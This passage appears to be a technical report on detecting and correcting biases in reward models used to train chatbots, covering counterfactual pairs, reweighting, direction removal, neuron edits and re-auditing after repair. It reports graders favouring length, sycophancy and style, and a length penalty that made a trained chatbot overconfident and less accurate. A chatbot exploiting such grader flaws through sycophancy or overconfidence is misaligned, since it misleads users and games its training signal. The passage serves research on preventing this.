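Here a is 1 if Response A has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and b is the same for Response B. Suppose labellers choose the longer of two equally good responses 73% of the time, which corresponds to a bias of 1.0. When the two scores are equal, a win for the longer response raises its score relative to the shorter one's with a strength of 0.27, while a win for the shorter response lowers it with a strength of 0.73. Since the longer response wins 73% of the time, these changes cancel on average and the scores stay equal.

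The researchers tested the method on chatbots trained with DPO. When they planted biases towards certain names, it removed 81% to 95% of the shift that ordinary DPO caused. With MultiPref's real labellers, it removed about half of the increase in length without lowering judged quality. The same term would fit into a reward model's loss, but the researchers didn't test that.

The developer has to name the features in advance. When the researchers named only one of two planted features, the method removed only part of that feature's bias and left the other bias in place. By default, the method keeps a named feature as common as it was in the original chatbot's output, which in effect treats the whole shared preference as bias. The developer can set a different target, but has to justify it with evidence from outside the labels.

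### Adding counterfactual pairs

A grader learns a shortcut when a feature predicts the label, so a developer can add pairs in which it doesn't. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for the five features on which they had compared graders with people:

1. Find training pairs in which neither response has the feature.
2. Have GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected response.
3. Make a new pair in which the original chosen response beats the altered one.
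4. Train the existing reward model further on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs, in some cases with 250 ordinary examples mixed in.

On average, the graders' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between how often graders and people preferred the altered version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench barely changed. The results varied a great deal by feature, as these changes in percentage points show:

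| Feature | Graders' preference for it | Graders' disagreement with people (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance. Disagreement may have risen for structure and sycophancy because the new pairs always put the feature in the losing response, which trains the graders to score it lower. The graders hadn't overvalued either feature, so further training made them undervalue both.

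A developer can avoid this by using such pairs only for features the grader overvalues. If the feature should make no difference, the developer can also add it to the chosen response in half of the pairs, so that it no longer predicts the label.

One set of pairs can address several biases. After training on 1,500 pairs that targeted length, jargon and vagueness together, the graders chose the longer response 45.2% of the time, down from 60.1%. This closed just over half of the gap between their rate and people's. Their RewardBench score fell by about 0.9%.

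### Finding shortcuts as training proceeds

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, use counterfactual responses to decide how much weight each original pair should get. Before training, simple rules produce plainer versions of each chosen response, for example by removing headings, repetition or an overconfident tone. During training, the current grader scores these versions as well as the original. The more its preference depends on the removed features, the less the pair counts:

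weight = max(0.1, 1 − sensitivity)

Sensitivity is the average change in the chosen response's lead, plus a penalty if the plainer version loses. For example, if the chosen response leads by 0.6 with headings and by 0.1 without them, the lead has changed by 0.5, so the pair gets half its normal weight.

The researchers trained graders on HelpSteer3-Preference and tested them on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the better response has the plainer style. The method raised accuracy from 41.3% to 50.0% for a four-billion-parameter grader and from 49.8% to 54.4% for an eight-billion-parameter grader. Accuracy on the easy part, where style favours the better response, hardly changed, so the graders hadn't simply learned to penalise polished responses. But guessing would score 50%, so the smaller grader was misled by style before the correction and did no better than chance after it.

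The method used 12% to 13% more computation. Calculating the weights only once, before training, lowered the smaller grader's score to 38.5%. The grader had not yet learned the shortcuts at that stage, so the weights penalised the wrong pairs. Training on the plainer versions as additional pairs worked better than ordinary training, but not as well as using them only to set weights.

### Removing a direction from the finished grader

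*One Bias After Another* tests whether simple arithmetic can remove a bias without retraining. A reward model's last layer turns an internal state, made up of thousands of numbers, into a score. The researchers average the states for long correct answers, subtract the average for short correct ones, and treat the result as the direction that represents length. They then remove the part of every new state along that direction.

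Suppose a grader's state has two numbers, the first representing length, and its last layer multiplies them by 0.5 and 1 and adds the results. A long answer with the state (3, 4) scores 5.5, and a short one with the state (1, 4) scores 4.5. Setting the first number to zero gives both answers a score of 4.0.

The researchers measured five biases in five reward models: three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, one from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), and an older one from OpenAssistant. To test for length bias, they took correct answers to school mathematics questions and padded them to almost three times their original length. The table shows how often each model scored a correct answer above an incorrect one of ordinary length.

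| Grader | Short correct answer | Padded correct answer | Padded, after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork (Qwen, 0.6 billion parameters) | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork (Qwen, 8 billion) | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Skywork (Llama, 8 billion) | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| Ai2 (Llama, 8 billion) | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |

The OpenAssistant grader performed at about chance, apart from a preference for long answers. The four newer graders were biased against length and often scored a wrong answer above a padded correct one. The researchers attribute this to earlier efforts to remove length bias. The correction improved graders with either bias, though the gain for the Llama-based Skywork grader was too small to be statistically significant.

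**Overconfidence.** Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The correction brought this drop close to zero, but it also removed some useful information. When the newer graders could identify the right answer, they preferred a direct correct answer to a hedged one at least 85% of the time before the correction and between 56% and 77% of the time after it.

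**Answer order.** All five graders were more accurate on multiple-choice questions when the right answer was in certain positions. The correction greatly reduced this effect in the OpenAssistant grader, but reduced it little or not at all in some of the others.

To test for sycophancy, the researchers had a user suggest a wrong answer to questions the graders could otherwise get right. The graders then preferred agreement with the user 24% to 63% of the time. Removing the direction for agreement made them agree less with correct users as well as incorrect ones. On one set of questions, the larger Qwen-based Skywork grader's acceptance of wrong suggestions fell from 36.5% to 16.0%, but its acceptance of correct suggestions on questions it had originally gotten wrong also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%.

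All five graders gave somewhat higher scores to text in the style typical of one Qwen model, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.37. The researchers think this bias is too entangled with content for a linear correction. Their evidence for this is weaker than it is for sycophancy, because after they removed one direction, a simple classifier could barely detect style in four of the five graders.

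The corrections need roughly 500 to 1,200 examples from each dataset. Applying the length, hedging and answer-order corrections together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. The researchers also had each grader choose the best of 64 answers to open-ended questions. The length correction improved four graders' choices but worsened the Ai2 grader's.

### Changing neurons or the scoring layer

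In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) change individual neurons instead. Their method, CIRM, uses 500 examples to find the neurons whose activity rises or falls most consistently with five features: length, number of paragraphs, words repeated from the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. It then sets those neurons, fewer than 2% of the total, to their median values for every response.

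CIRM had little effect on the graders. On the hard part of RM-Bench, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 47.6% for one grader and fell from 49.8% to 49.0% for the other, FsfairX. When FsfairX labelled new pairs, it chose the longer response 63% of the time both with and without CIRM. Training chatbots on the labels made with CIRM raised their length-corrected win rates by 0.4 to 4.4 points. A flat length penalty raised those rates more in every case but lowered the chatbots' ordinary win rates.

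*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) edits only the weights of the grader's last layer. It prepares a correction for each of several features, limiting its strength so that accuracy on ordinary pairs doesn't fall too far. For a new dataset, it applies the corrections for whichever features most affect the scores, without needing new labels. Across five graders, it raised accuracy on three bias benchmarks by an average of 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points, more than either of two retraining methods.

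At least two of those benchmarks use pairs in which style favours the worse response, so a grader that had learned to penalise style would also do well on them. A feature can also affect scores strongly because it matters for those prompts, and the method can't determine whether it does without labels.

### When the feature sometimes makes an answer better

Extra length usually improves a tutorial and worsens the answer to a yes-or-no question. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) questions whether a perfect grader's scores would be uncorrelated with length, since people often value detail and sometimes ask for it.

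Suppose reference labels show that a longer response deserves 0.8 points more for a tutorial and 0.8 points less for a yes-or-no question, but the grader has learned to add 0.4 points in both cases.

| | Tutorial | Yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|
| Correct effect of length | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| Grader's effect | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| After a flat penalty of 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| After a flat penalty of 0.8 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

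The first penalty makes the grader neutral on length, which is wrong for both kinds of prompt. The second halves the remaining error on yes-or-no questions but makes the grader prefer short tutorials. No flat penalty can fix both, because it changes the effect of length equally for both kinds of prompt, while the correct effects differ by 1.6 points.

Shinoda and colleagues tested an earlier method that estimates how much of each score is due to length and subtracts that amount. With the reward model FsfairX, the method raised accuracy from 49.8% to 80.1% on pairs where the plainer response was better, but lowered it from 88.4% to 59.6% on pairs where the more polished response was better. Overall accuracy stayed at 71.3%.

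A better correction first measures the feature separately for each kind of prompt. The company can have its reference panel judge counterfactual pairs for tutorials, factual questions and so on, then add training pairs only where the grader and panel differ. The amount of the feature also matters. People in *Cheems* liked extra length only up to a point, so a fixed penalty per word would be wrong even for a single kind of prompt.

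In some cases it is clearer what a correction should achieve. *One Bias After Another* aims only to stop padding from changing whether its graders rank a correct answer above an incorrect one, not to make them neutral about length in general. A company can apply that standard wherever it can check the facts, and leave preferences about detail to the panel.

### Auditing again after the repair

Correcting one bias can introduce another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small chatbot with a Skywork grader and subtracted up to 8 points from the grader's score for every 100 tokens. As intended, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens. But the chatbot's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty changed neither, so the penalty was responsible. This is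 probably because cutting words discourages hedging, which graders already tend to score low.

The company should therefore rerun the whole audit, including features that previously showed no bias. It should use new counterfactual pairs, because a grader may do well on the pairs used to correct it and still be biased. It should also repeat the search for unsuspected biases, since the new problem may not be on the original list.

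Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can always distinguish a successful repair of the grader from a harmful one, even if the test includes the true quality of every response. In their proof, the same repaired grader has the same test results but leads to four different outcomes, depending on which chatbot the training starts from. Training leads the chatbot to write responses unlike those in the test, and the grader may score them inaccurately.

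They recommend using the repaired grader to train at least two chatbots from different families, or to pick the best of many answers from each, and then measuring the correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy of the resulting answers. They surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported enough evidence to show that one bias had been removed without another replacing it.

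The company also needs to compare the spread of scores before and after the repair. In *One Bias After Another*, the correction for hedging shrank one Skywork grader's average gap between good and bad responses from 20.2 points to 5.2. If the KL penalty stays the same, a drop that size has roughly the same effect as making the penalty four times as heavy, so the chatbot would change less in training. It might then look less biased only because it had learned less from the grader. To rule this out, the company can adjust the penalty to match the new spread, then compare the resulting chatbot with one trained from the same starting point on the unrepaired grader.
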